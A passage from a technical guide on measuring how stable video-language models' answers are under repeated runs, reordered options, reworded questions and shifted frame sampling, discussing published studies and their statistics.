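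The excess estimates how much instability reordering adds across the whole set of questions, but it cannot show which individual answers changed because of the order. Paruchuri and colleagues warn about this limit, and add that the difference can be negative and that they give no uncertainty estimate for it. The image set had 195 usable questions, so Flash's 4 points amount to about eight questions. If the two sets of flips were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. A tester can get a confidence interval by resampling the questions, or whole videos, and recomputing both flip rates each time.

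The subtraction also works badly when the floor is high. Suppose that noise alone would flip a share s of the questions, that reordering alone would flip a share o, and that the two are independent. A question then flips under reordering unless it escapes both, so

F_reordered − F_same = (s + o − s × o) − s = o × (1 − s)

If reordering alone would flip 30% of the questions, the excess is 29 points with a floor of 3%, but only 12 points with a floor of 60%. Dividing the excess by 1 − s would correct this if noise and reordering flipped answers independently. They probably don't, because a question on which two options are nearly tied is vulnerable to both.

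Paruchuri and colleagues encountered this problem at higher temperatures. For reordered options, Flash's estimated excess fell from 4.9 points at temperature 0 to an average of 2.2 points at 0.7 and 1.0, and Pro's fell from 5.2 to 1.7. They concluded that the subtraction is not a stable measure at temperatures of 0.7 and above. Many of the answers that reordering would have flipped were now flipping anyway, so the smaller excess does not mean that the models became less sensitive to order.

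Testers can also underestimate run-to-run noise if they send the repeats under conditions that are too alike. If a tester sends the six identical requests within a minute and the six reordered ones over the following week, the second set is affected by changes in server load, and perhaps in the model itself, that the first set misses. Subtracting the first set's variation from the second's then makes those changes look like an effect of the order. Mixing the repeated and reordered requests in one random sequence avoids this.

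Commercial models can have much higher noise floors than the video models in the table. When Paruchuri and colleagues sent each request three times to six commercial models, the rate of disagreement ranged from 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.0% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Some of this disagreement may be deliberate randomness, because the services hosting the Claude and ChatGPT models did not accept a temperature setting. The questions also involved text and images but no video. Even so, anyone testing a hosted model has to measure its floor rather than assume it is only 2% or 3%.

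### Repeated runs on other video tasks

Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models*, ran GPT-4o three times under identical conditions on the task of finding the frame that best matches a written bug report. They took 350 short gameplay videos from the reports of a commercial shooting game, reduced them to a median of about ten frames each, and gave the model those frames with a summary of the report. The model ranked the frames that showed the bug, or returned nothing if none did.

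The overall score barely changed. F1, which combines the share of returned frames that are correct with the share of bugs found, was 0.79, 0.79 and 0.78. The results for individual videos were much less steady:

| Correct runs out of three | Videos |
|---|---|
| 3 | 183 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 0 | 94 |

Over the three runs, 73 videos (21%) changed between correct and incorrect at least once. Strict accuracy was 52%, and any-condition accuracy was 73%.

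Lu and colleagues report a 98% chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, but their own counts give 73%. They calculated the chance from a 68% success rate for a single run, assuming that the runs were independent. (Their formula actually gives 97%.) But the same 94 videos failed in all three runs, so the runs were far from independent. The published counts do not fully agree, because the totals for the three runs include 42 more correct results than the table above. Even if each of those came from a different video that the table lists as never correct, only 85% of videos would have at least one success. Anyone who plans to run a model several times and keep the best result should count successes per video, because assuming independence can greatly overestimate the chance of success.

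The second example is a model used as a judge. *Video-Bench* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate AI-generated videos, and tested the stability of its ratings for imaging quality, which is scored from 1 to 5 based on defects such as blur and noise. GPT-4o gave 67% of the videos the same rating in all three runs, which used identical, supposedly deterministic settings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.867, which *Video-Bench* presents as evidence of high agreement.

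An alpha of 0.867 is compatible with 67% exact agreement only if alpha treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. When a video's three ratings are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs disagree. This happened for 33% of videos, so the observed disagreement is at least 22%. Chance disagreement among five categories cannot exceed 80%, so the version of alpha for unordered categories could be at most 1 − 0.22/0.80, or about 0.73. Counting near misses as partial agreement is reasonable for ratings, but the options in a multiple-choice question have no such order, so 67% is the better guide to how often an exact answer would repeat.

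Both studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and neither asked multiple-choice questions about the videos, so their percentages don't establish a minimum for current models on video benchmarks.

### How many repeats, at what temperature, and what to record

The number of repeats needed depends on the score. For flip rate, the tester needs as many identical runs as there are changed conditions, as explained above. For pairwise disagreement or consensus answers, one full re-run gives an estimate. With 500 questions and a noise floor of 3%, that estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to interpret a change that affects 20% of answers but not one that affects 5%.

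Temperature 0 is a good setting for testing whether a change to the input matters, because it keeps the noise floor low, but it won't show what users will see if the product runs at a higher temperature. To predict that, the tester should use the product's temperature, draw several answers under each condition with different seeds, and compare the consensus answers. The tester still needs to measure a separate noise floor for consensus answers, because they also vary between runs. For example, if a model picks one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two single answers disagree 42% of the time, and two consensus answers based on nine draws each still disagree 18% of the time.

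Yuan and colleagues recommend either several runs at a temperature above zero, reported with error bars, or a single greedy run in FP32. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and limits divergence to under 3.4% of problems. ReproFuse, a newer method from Cooper and colleagues, performs additions in a fixed order and gave bit-identical results for the layers it covers on three types of GPU. Both groups tested text models. These methods help a tester isolate the effect of a change, but if users will run the model in BF16, its noise floor in BF16 is still the one that matters to them.

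A report should state the exact model version, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size, the software versions, the temperature and the seeds. For a hosted model, most of the hardware details are unavailable, and the report should instead give the dates of access, since a provider can update a model without changing its name. Paruchuri and colleagues give theirs as 4 to 25 May 2026.

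The tester should also save the full prompt exactly as the model received it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When tests ran past midnight, the change of date made outputs from different GPUs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched, which looked like hardware noise until they held the date constant.

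## Changing the wording and the order of the options

Once a tester knows how many answers change when the same prompt is repeated, they can then change the prompt's text while keeping the frames the same. Shuffling the answer options is the easiest change, because a program can do it for a whole benchmark and the question almost always keeps its meaning. Rewording the question takes more care, and there is much less evidence about how it affects answers to video questions.

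### Turning letters back into options

Suppose a program numbers the options of the cup question from 1 to 4 (ate the medicine, tidied up the blanket, put down the cup, took the box) and then shows them in the order 4, 1, 3, 2. A now stands for the box, B for the medicine, C for the cup and D for the blanket. A model that replies "A" to both versions has changed its answer from the medicine to the box, while one that replies "A" and then "B" has chosen the medicine both times.

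The program therefore has to store each order and look up every reply in it. If π(j) is the number of the option in position j, a reply with the j-th letter means option π(j). To find the new letter of the correct option, the program does the opposite lookup and searches for the position that holds option 3. The two are easy to mix up, and the mistake can make a consistent model look inconsistent. In this example the reply "B" means option 1, the medicine, but the wrong lookup finds option 2 in the fourth position and so records option 4, the box. Reversing the options won't reveal the bug, because both lookups then give the same result. A better check is to feed the program the letter printed next to the correct option under every order and confirm that it scores 100%.

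Shuffling the options makes some questions unusable. "All of the above" makes no sense as the first option, and "both A and B" refers to different answers once the options labelled A and B change. Paruchuri and colleagues had a similar problem when they shuffled sets of images, because some questions referred to an image by its position. They dropped 52 of the 70 questions from one dataset and 5 of the 200 from another. Because the share of unusable questions can vary this much between datasets, a tester should screen the questions before running anything.

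### CircularEval

Image benchmarks dealt with option order before video benchmarks did. MMBench, which Liu, Duan and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the CircularEval procedure. The tester asks each question once for every rotation of its options, so a four-option question appears in the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly in every rotation.

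The correct option appears under each letter exactly once, so a model that always answers "A" is right in only one of the four orderings and gets no credit. Random guessing gets credit on one in 256 four-option questions. It succeeds more often when there are fewer options, on one in 27 three-option questions and one in four yes/no questions.

A CircularEval score is a form of strict accuracy, so it cannot distinguish a model that picks the same wrong option every time from one that picks a different option every time, since both get zero. The rotations also cover only four of the 24 possible orders, and those four are rather alike, with option 2 directly after option 1 in three of them.

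Zhu and colleagues applied the all-correct rule to 3,000 of their video results. Average accuracy under a single order was 56.0%, but only 34.0% of the questions earned credit. They shuffled the options randomly, and a question appears to have earned credit only if the answer was correct under all ten orders. Requiring correct answers under only four or five true rotations would probably give a somewhat higher score.

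### Ten orders on three video benchmarks

In the main part of that study, every question appeared with its options in the original order and in nine random shuffles, which were the same for all three models. For each set of 500 questions, the table gives the flip rate over the ten orders and then the accuracy gap between the best and worst orders.

| Model | EgoSchema | MVBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
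| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8%, 5.8 points | 66.4%, 4.6 points | 47.8%, 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.8%, 3.2 points | 58.2%, 4.0 points | 51.8%, 3.8 points |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.6%, 5.4 points | 54.8%, 4.0 points | 51.6%, 2.2 points |

The nine flip rates average 54.0%, the overall figure given earlier. Of the answers that were correct under a single order, 39.2% were wrong under at least one other order. Only 9.3% differed from the consensus answer over all ten orders.

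The accuracy gaps are about what we would expect if reordering the options changed answers at random. Suppose that a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong from one order to the next, and that no order is better than any other. Across ten orders of 500 questions, the best and worst accuracies would then differ by about 4.4 points. The nine gaps in the table average 4.0. If answers changed at the same rate on all 2,700 questions of Video-MME, the expected gap would shrink to about 1.9 points. A bigger benchmark would therefore make the score look steadier, even though individual answers would change just as often.

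When two models have similar scores, even a gap of a few points can matter. This is how using a single option order could reverse the ranking of InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL described earlier.

### How many orders to use

Zhu and colleagues also drew smaller sets of orders from their ten to see how quickly the flip rate rises.

| Number of orders | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
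| Flip rate | 25.3% | 36.4% | 42.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 54.0% |

The figure for two orders is also the average pairwise disagreement, so on average, answers differ between two orders for about one question in four. If all questions were equally unstable at that level, the flip rate over ten orders would be about 80%. The actual rate was 54%, so a large group of questions is stable and the flips are concentrated in the rest.

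Zhu and colleagues describe the ten-order rate as converged. That seems slightly too strong to me, because each of the last two orders still added a full percentage point, and four- and five-option questions have 24 and 120 possible orders. The rate for three-option questions is exact, because the ten draws covered all six possible orders. It was also the highest, at 63.5%, compared with 50.2% for four options and 51.7% for five. All the three-option questions come from MVBench, so the difference may be due more to that benchmark than to the number of options.

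A common shortcut is to run only the original order and its reverse. On the questions for which the study included both, answers flipped on 32.2% with these two orders and on 58.3% with the ten orders. Two orders are enough to show that a model has a problem, but they miss many of the affected questions. I would use at least six orders in a study that has to identify unstable questions.

### Why the order changes the answer

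Models prefer certain letters, but this preference explains only a small part of the flips. Zhu and colleagues found that the two Qwen models gave their most frequent option in 81% of the orders on average and their most frequent letter in 46%. The second figure indicates only a weak preference, because a model with no letter preference would still give its most frequent letter in roughly 40% of ten random orders by chance. Removing the letters and matching the model's text to an unlabelled list reduced the flip rate only from 53% to 49%, on a sample of just 100 questions.

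A better predictor of flips is the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two leading options on a single pass. When Zhu and colleagues ranked 1,350 results by margin, 89.6% of the lowest fifth flipped, compared with 48.5% of the rest. A tester who can read the option probabilities can thus flag the answers most likely to flip without running any more orders. But the lowest fifth contained only 31.6% of all the flips, so a reasonably large margin does not guarantee stability.

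Removing the video makes the answers much less stable. Even with the video, Qwen3-VL had a flip rate of 50.3%. Without it, the flip rate rose to 79.9%, and accuracy fell from 57.7% to 38.5%. Random guessing would give about 25% on this mix of questions, so the text alone still helped the model. I think the model only weakly favors any option without the video, so the order of the options has more influence on its answer.

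Some of the instability comes from the questions themselves. On EgoSchema, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL both flipped on 32.0% of questions, compared with the 21.5% expected if their flips were independent. Exactly one of the two flipped on another 29.6%, and these flips are harder to attribute to the benchmark. Questions on which several models flip are worth checking by hand, since some may have two defensible answers.

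### An audit of 18 models

The video study covers only open models with seven or eight billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether stronger models have the same problem. Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models, including the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models available in May 2026, on 12 datasets in more than 400,000 trials. They used sets of images and text but no video clips. For each question, they presented one of five kinds of material in six different orders.

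| What they reordered | Average flip rate, 18 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% |
| Ranked documents from a search | 26% | 8% |
| Images in a set | 24% | 10% |
| Mixed text and images | 50% | 25% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average flip rate over the five kinds, at 13.4%, and Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, the smallest model in the audit, had the highest, at 62%. The 50% average for mixed material is less certain than the other averages because a language model graded those answers. In a check on one of the datasets, the language model's grades produced a flip rate 5 to 11 points higher than direct comparison with the answer key.

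Only the row for answer options applies directly to questions about a single clip, because shuffling the frames of a video changes what happens in it, whereas the order of separate photographs should not matter. Even the options row is limited evidence, since it appears to rest on two text-only datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate under reordered options was 29% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, compared with 10% on MMLU-Pro, one of the text-only sets. The samples had at most 100 questions and MathVision may simply be harder, but the low text-only figures are a poor guide to how stable these models' answers would be on video.

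More capable models flipped less often. The rank correlation between capability and flip rate was about −0.95, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. Paruchuri and colleagues warn against treating this as a general law, because they estimated capability from the same trials that produced the flips and because models from the same family are not independent examples.

There is also an arithmetic reason to expect a strong correlation. When a question has one correct answer, it can flip only if at least one of its answers is wrong. If a model's average accuracy over K orders is A, then

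F ≤ K × (1 − A)

When each question is tested with six option orders, a model that is right 98% of the time can have a flip rate of at most 12%, while a model that is right half the time could flip on every question. High accuracy alone therefore explains some of the stability of strong models. Comparing models of similar accuracy, or looking only at the questions that a model sometimes gets wrong, is more informative.

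Newer or larger models are not always steadier. Zhu and colleagues found a flip rate of 50.9% for InternVL3.5-8B, hardly an improvement on its predecessor, InternVL2.5-8B. In the larger audit, Qwen3.5-VL's average flip rate fell from 62% to 31% as its size grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, but InternVL3.5's stayed at about 40% from 4 to 38 billion.

### Attempts to remove the effect

If the order of the options matters, an evaluator could ask each question under several orders and take a vote. Zhu and colleagues found that a vote over ten orders raised accuracy by 1.7 points on average. But much of the instability remained, as two votes based on separate sets of four orders disagreed on 18.2% of questions.

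The researchers also tried to reduce flips by fine-tuning seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 5,000 questions, six of them with a training objective that rewarded consistency. None of the seven reduced flips by a statistically significant amount. In the worst case, training made the model's preferences among the options more equal, and the flip rate rose from 53.3% to 80.0%. These experiments changed only a small set of added weights, so they don't rule out success with other kinds of training.

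Paruchuri and colleagues tested a prompt that makes the model put the evidence into a standard form before it answers. On medical questions with passages of text, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 26% to 30%. It made no difference for either model on MathVision. A simpler policy was to ask twice and keep only the answers that agreed. The two answers agreed on about 80% of the questions, and 64.8% of those answers were right, compared with 62.9% when asking once and keeping every answer. The policy therefore doubles the number of queries and leaves about a fifth of the questions unanswered for a small difference in accuracy.

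The practical choice for measurement is to report the flip rate and to average the accuracy over different orders of the options. This doesn't make the model more consistent, but the published score no longer depends on one arbitrary order.

### Writing fair rewordings

A program can verify that a question has the same options after they are shuffled, but no check that simple exists for a reworded question. Small changes in wording can alter the correct answer, give it away or make the question harder to read. Here are four attempts to reword "What happened after the person took the food?"

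| Rewording | Assessment |
|---|---|
| What did the person do after taking the food? | Usable, since every option is something the person might do |
| What did the person do immediately after taking the food? | Narrower, so the answer could change if something happened in between |
| What did the person put down after taking the food? | Gives away the answer, because only one option involves putting something down |
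| Subsequent to acquiring the food, what action did the person undertake? | Same meaning, but harder to read |

A person or a language model can write the candidate rewordings of the question. I would avoid using the model under test, since its own phrasing may be unusually easy for it. The tester should tell the writer to keep names, numbers, negations and words such as "before", "after", "first" and "while", because many video questions depend on them. Changes like those Jung and colleagues made, such as replacing a verb or switching to the passive, are a reasonable start. The answer options should keep their wording and order, so that any effect comes from rewording the question.

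To check that a rewording keeps the meaning, someone who has not seen the answer key reads both versions and decides whether any video could make the same answer right for the first and wrong for the second. This test works better than asking whether the versions are similar, because swapping "before" for "after" changes the meaning but leaves the sentences very similar. A second person then watches the clip and answers the reworded question. If their answer differs from the key, the rewording needs rechecking, although sometimes the key itself is wrong.

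Whether rewording a question changes its difficulty needs a separate check. One way is to run both versions without any frames. Qwen3-VL got 38.5% of questions right with no video, so the text of these benchmarks already contains clues. If a set of rewordings raises that blind accuracy, it has probably added more. Testing several models also helps, because if they all do worse on one rewording, the problem is more likely to be in the text than in the models. The tester should decide which questions to exclude before looking at the flip rate of the model under test, because afterwards it is tempting to drop the ones that make the model look bad.

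Some systems read the question before choosing the frames. *HFS* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a small language model to pick 16 frames out of 128 based on the question and its answer options. Rewording the question or reordering the options can therefore change which frames the model sees, and the answer may change as a result. To separate this effect from the direct effect of the wording or order, the tester can save the frames chosen for the original question and reuse them for the other versions. A second run in which the system chooses frames freely shows what a user would experience.

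### What happens when the question changes

Published results for video questions mostly concern accuracy. In *Before It Fades*, Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make models more sensitive to the order of events and check that it works under different prompts. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the yes/no questions from TempCompass, a benchmark about motion and the order of events, in three forms. Accuracy was 72.5% with the original questions, 72.7% with "Based on the video" added in front, and 73.4% with "Could you tell me" added.

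These changes are very mild, since the words of the question itself stay the same. The accuracies also barely constrain how many answers changed. On a yes/no question, changing an answer always makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so a rise from 72.5% to 73.4% could mean that anywhere from 0.9% to 54.1% of the answers changed. Shin and colleagues test whether their method differs significantly from the unmodified model under each prompt, but not whether the prompts lead to different answers.

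The size of the improvement depended on the prompt. The method added 3.0 points with the original questions, 3.7 with the first prefix and 2.2 with the second. All three gains were statistically significant, so the conclusion that the method helps holds for each prompt. But a paper that used only one of them could have reported a gain as small as 2.2 points or as large as 3.7.

The best item-level evidence on rewording alone comes from Faghih and colleagues' study of a text model, Qwen3 1.7B. Rewording left accuracy the same but changed the grades on 23.1% of questions. The model is small and answered in its own words, so the percentage may not apply to a larger video model choosing among four options. The study still shows that gains and losses on individual questions cancel out with rewording, as they do with option order.

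The closest results for video suggest that rewording matters, but they don't include a flip rate for ordinary questions with a fixed set of options. A failure on Zhang and colleagues' robustness score could come from either the rephrased question or the misleading hint. Jung and colleagues reworded descriptions for temporal grounding, which is a different task.

Measuring how often rewording changes a model's answers would not be difficult. A tester could take 500 questions, write two checked rewordings of each, and run all three versions with the same frames and option order. That takes 1,500 passes, plus another 1,000 to repeat the original wording twice and measure the re-run floor over the same number of runs. The result would hold only for that option order. Since about a quarter of the answers already differ between any two orders, I would repeat the test under a few more orders before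 claiming that a model is robust to wording.

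## Changing which frames the model sees

A tester can also change the frames, by varying either their positions in the video or their number, while keeping the wording, option order and decoding settings fixed. A changed answer is then harder to interpret because the model has different evidence.

### The evenly spaced grid

Most evaluation software spreads the frames evenly over the clip. The program takes frame i at time

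t_i = (i + φ) × T / b, for i = 0, 1, …, b − 1

T is the length of the clip, b is the frame budget, and φ is the sampling offset, a fraction from 0 up to 1. The formula divides the clip into b cells of length T/b, and φ sets how far into each cell the frame lies.

With a budget of eight frames, an 80-second clip divides into 10-second cells. An offset of 0 puts a frame at the start of each cell, at 0, 10, 20, ..., 70 seconds. An offset of one half puts each frame five seconds later, from 5 to 75 seconds. Both grids are evenly spaced but share no frames.

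Suppose a question depends on a three-second action that could happen anywhere in the clip. Each grid has about a 30% chance of including it. The frames of one grid are at least five seconds from those of the other, so the action cannot appear in both. About 60% of the time, only one grid includes the action, and the rest of the time neither does. With the same number of frames, longer videos have wider gaps. The videos in *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a benchmark for very long videos, average 109 minutes, so 64 frames would be about 102 seconds apart.

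Zhu and colleagues found four versions of "uniform" sampling in software that people already use. On the 80-second clip, they would pick roughly these frames:

| Version | Times in seconds |
|---|---|
| Start of each cell | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Middle of each cell | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 |
| Even spacing from the first frame to the last | 0, 11.4, 22.9, 34.3, 45.7, 57.1, 68.6, 80 |
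| One frame per second, then even spacing among those | 0, 11, 23, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79 |

On its own, "we sampled eight frames uniformly" could mean any of these. Zhu and colleagues knew of no benchmark that specifies which one it uses, but *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of videos that present data, reports taking its frames from the midpoints of equal segments.

### Moving the grid

To measure the effect of the offset, Zhu and colleagues gave each model about 600 questions, 200 from each of their three benchmarks, with eight frames per video. They used offsets of 0, one third and two thirds. At each offset they ran the same ten option orders and took the consensus answer.

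| Model | Consensus differs between two offsets | Consensus changes at least once over three offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.7% | 26.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 15.6% | 22.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.2% | 22.2% |

Every model's accuracy changed by less than two points between offsets. The disagreement was far above the re-run floors, which were 2% to 4% for the two Qwen models and zero for InternVL2.5. InternVL3.5 has a newer language model than InternVL2.5, but its answers were hardly any steadier.

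The effect was larger on longer videos. For Qwen2.5-VL, moving the grid changed 11.2% of consensus answers on MVBench and 29.5% on Video-MME. Eight frames are about two seconds apart in an average MVBench clip and about two minutes apart in an average Video-MME video, so a shift of a third of a cell moves each frame much further in time on Video-MME.

Testing three offsets doesn't reveal every unstable question. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL at 13 offsets, the model still gave different answers at a pair of offsets about 20% of the time on average, but 49.3% of the consensus answers changed at one or more of the 13. A flip rate over offsets should therefore be reported with the number of offsets, just as a flip rate over option orders should be reported with the number of orders.

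Sampling more frames reduces disagreement, but slowly. On EgoSchema, Qwen2.5-VL's consensus answers differed between two offsets on 24.0% of questions with 4 frames and 12.4% with 32. On Video-MME, the same increase in frames cut disagreement from 34.7% to 22.1%. Each doubling removed only 14% to 20% of the disagreement. If that trend continued, disagreement would reach the model's re-run floor at about 1,400 frames on EgoSchema and at more than 100,000 on Video-MME, roughly the number of frames in an hour of video. The trend may well break long before then, but nothing in the results for the four frame budgets suggests that a modest increase would solve the problem.

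Zhu and colleagues describe 32 frames as the upper end of what deployed systems use. That is too low, since Qwen2.5-VL's developers allow up to 768 frames in their own evaluations. Nobody has yet published the same test with that many frames.

### Samplers already in use

Real evaluation software might avoid the problem seen with the experimental offsets of one third and two thirds, so Zhu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-VL with all four samplers in the table above. Accuracy ranged only from 51.1% to 52.3%, but the consensus answers differed between any two samplers on 11.7% to 23.6% of the questions, and between at least one pair on a third of the questions.

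The 23.6% came from the samplers that use the start and the middle of each cell. Their grids have the same spacing and are offset by half a cell, the largest offset possible between two such grids. Their accuracies differed by only 0.7 points. Two laboratories could therefore truthfully describe their sampling as uniform and publish nearly the same score for the same model, yet get different answers to almost a quarter of the questions.

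The offset can also affect the measured gap between two models. Qwen3-VL led Qwen2.5-VL by 3.97, 6.08 or 6.74 points depending on the offset, a swing of 2.77 points. Qwen3-VL was ahead at all three offsets, and the evidence for the swing is weak, with a p-value of 0.048 after averaging over ten option orders. With a single order, as most benchmarks would measure it, the swing ranged from 0.3 to 5.0 points and was significant for only one of the ten orders.

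Published scores vary for a simpler reason too, because developers choose their own frame budgets. Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025), in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, gave four small models exactly the same frames, two per second with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 96 per video. Three of the models had comparable published scores on MVBench:

| Model | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy with the same frames for all |
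|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Ovis2-2B | 64.9% | 65.8% |

Ovis2 went from last to first, although the three scores in the right-hand column are too close to rank the models reliably. Ovis2's developers had used at most 12 frames. InternVL3 lost five points, and its developers had used 16 frames per clip. Brkic and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because two frames per second miss fast actions in short clips. This explanation can only apply to clips under eight seconds, because longer clips yield more than 16 frames at that rate, and the average MVBench clip lasts about 16 seconds. Some of the drop may come from other differences between the two evaluations, such as the prompt.

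The same study tested two programs that pick informative frames instead of evenly spaced ones. On Video-MME, even spacing gave the highest accuracy for all four models. On MVBench, one of the programs raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 64.3% to 68.4% but lowered InternVL3's from 65.1% to 63.1%. How frames are chosen can therefore favor one model over another, even when every model receives the same frames.

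### Averaging over several grids

If the offset is arbitrary, an evaluator can use several offsets and combine the results. Zhu and colleagues call their version PhaseFusion, and it works as follows:

1. Take three grids of eight frames, at offsets of 0, one third and two thirds. In the 80-second clip, they start at 0, 3.3 and 6.7 seconds. Together they form an even grid of 24 frames.
2. Run the model once on each grid with the same question and option order, and read the probability it gives to each answer letter.
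3. Rescale each set of probabilities to add up to 1, and translate the letters back into options.
4. Average the three probabilities for each option and choose the option with the highest average.

Here is an invented example for the question about what the person did after taking the food, where only the second grid has a frame that shows the cup:

| Offset | Medicine | Blanket | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
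| 0 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| One third | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Two thirds | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

A majority vote would choose the medicine by two to one. Averaging chooses the cup, because the model was much more confident in the pass that showed it the cup than in the two where it was guessing. In the real tests, averaging gave the right answer on 59.3% of the questions and voting on 57.8%.

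To test stability, the researchers sampled every frame later by 1/48 of the clip's length and counted how many of Qwen3-VL's answers changed. This shift is half the spacing of the combined 24-frame grid, or 1.7 seconds in the 80-second clip.

| Method | Answers changed by the shift | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 8 frames | 18.2% | 0.99 s |
| One pass over 24 frames | 13.3% | 2.86 s |
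| Three passes over 8 frames, averaged | 10.1% | 3.18 s |

Showing the model all 24 frames at once accounts for more than half of the improvement. Averaging reduces the changes by another 3.2 points, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.032). The remaining 10.1% is several times the model's re-run floor.

Averaging also helped when the researchers drew frames at random, so the benefit does not depend on the particular offsets. Between two random draws, 19.6% of answers changed with a single eight-frame pass, and 12.0% changed with the average of three passes.

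The method triples the number of passes, but together they need less computation for attention than one long pass. Attention compares every piece of the input with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of frames. Three passes over 8 frames take 3 × 8² = 192 units, compared with 24² = 576 for one pass over all 24. However, the table shows that this saved no time in practice, because each pass repeats the fixed work of loading frames and reading the prompt.

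Averaging over grids at two offsets was no more accurate than using either grid alone, and five grids were no better than three. Compared with a single eight-frame pass, three grids raised accuracy on Video-MME by 4.4 points for Qwen3-VL and 5.0 for MiMo-VL, but by only 0.6 for Qwen2.5-VL. On the shorter videos of the other two benchmarks, none of the gains was significant. Averaging did not reduce the rate of flips from option order, which stayed at about 53%. It also requires the probability of each option, which an evaluator cannot always get from a hosted model.

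A year earlier, *Video Parallel Scaling* (Chung, Nam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method that runs several passes in parallel, each with its own offset. At every step, it averages the next-token probabilities over all the passes, picks one token, and adds it to the text of every pass. This also works for answers in whole sentences, whereas averaging over option letters works only for multiple choice.

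With four passes of 32 frames each, accuracy on Video-MME rose from 53.5% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 59.8% to 62.2% for InternVL3-8B, and from 47.1% to 48.0% for Gemma3-12B. Voting among several answers drawn from the same frames helped less, which suggests that the new frames matter, not only the extra passes. When the models wrote descriptions, a language model graded the averaged version higher in 9 of 12 comparisons. Chung and colleagues measured how good the answers were, not how often they changed, so only the later study provides evidence that averaging makes answers steadier.

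### Changing the frame budget

Giving the model more frames usually raises its accuracy up to a point, after which the curve flattens. Sun and colleagues looked at what happens to individual questions along such a curve. Their central example is Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 786 questions about short Video-MME videos:

| Frames | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 69.0% | 72.6% | 76.5% | 75.8% |

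When the input increased from 128 to 256 frames, 23 right answers became wrong and 18 wrong answers became right. These 41 changes affected 5.2% of the questions, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A re-run reproduced every answer, so random variation in the computation does not explain the changes.

Sun and colleagues recommend 128 frames over 256 for this model because accuracy is higher, but the counts do not support that. McNemar's statistic is (18 − 23)² / 41, or about 0.6, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. On this evidence, the two budgets are about equally accurate on average.

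The wider study covered five open models. Four of them answered questions from two lengths of Video-MME video, from Video-MME-v2 and from MLVU, a benchmark that includes videos of up to two hours. Each model answered every question with no frames and with 16, 32 and 64 frames. Two figures summarize the results:

- If someone could choose the best condition separately for each question, accuracy would be 8.8 to 18.9 points higher than under the best single condition.
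- Between 12.5% and 25.5% of questions were right at a lower budget and wrong at a higher one.

The fifth model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, could take at most 32 frames. On the two question sets it answered, its gaps were about 12 points. It got 16% of questions in one set and 18% in the other right at a lower frame budget but wrong at a higher one.

The figures don't establish that each question has its own ideal number of frames. Lucky guesses inflate any-condition accuracy, which takes the best condition for each question. Suppose a model knows the answers to 65% of four-option questions and guesses afresh on the rest under each of the four conditions. Its expected accuracy is 74% under every condition, but it gets 89% of the questions right at least once, a gap of 15 points. It also gets about 18% of the questions right at a lower budget and wrong at a higher one. Both the gap and the 18% fall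 inside the published ranges, although no question in this example has an ideal budget.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the even grid with a random selection of frames, keeping the budget at 64. Accuracy barely changed, from 73.9% to 74.1%, but 18 right answers became wrong and 19 wrong answers became right. Those 37 changes are nearly as many as the 41 that came from doubling the budget from 128 to 256 frames. A study of frame budgets therefore needs a control that changes the frames but not their number. Without one, researchers will attribute to the budget the changes that any new set of frames would have caused.

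Frame size needs the same care, because if the software shrinks frames to fit more of them in, a test of the frame budget is partly a test of resolution. With the total number of pixels held roughly constant, 128 small frames gave 75.3% accuracy and 32 large frames gave 71.1%. The model answered 71 questions correctly only with the small frames, but it also answered 38 correctly only with the large ones.

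Three technical details in the study are useful warnings for anyone repeating it:

- Extracting the frames in advance at one per second, instead of reading them from the original video, gave a different result on about 8% of questions at 64 frames. The software version had changed as well, so the cause is unclear.
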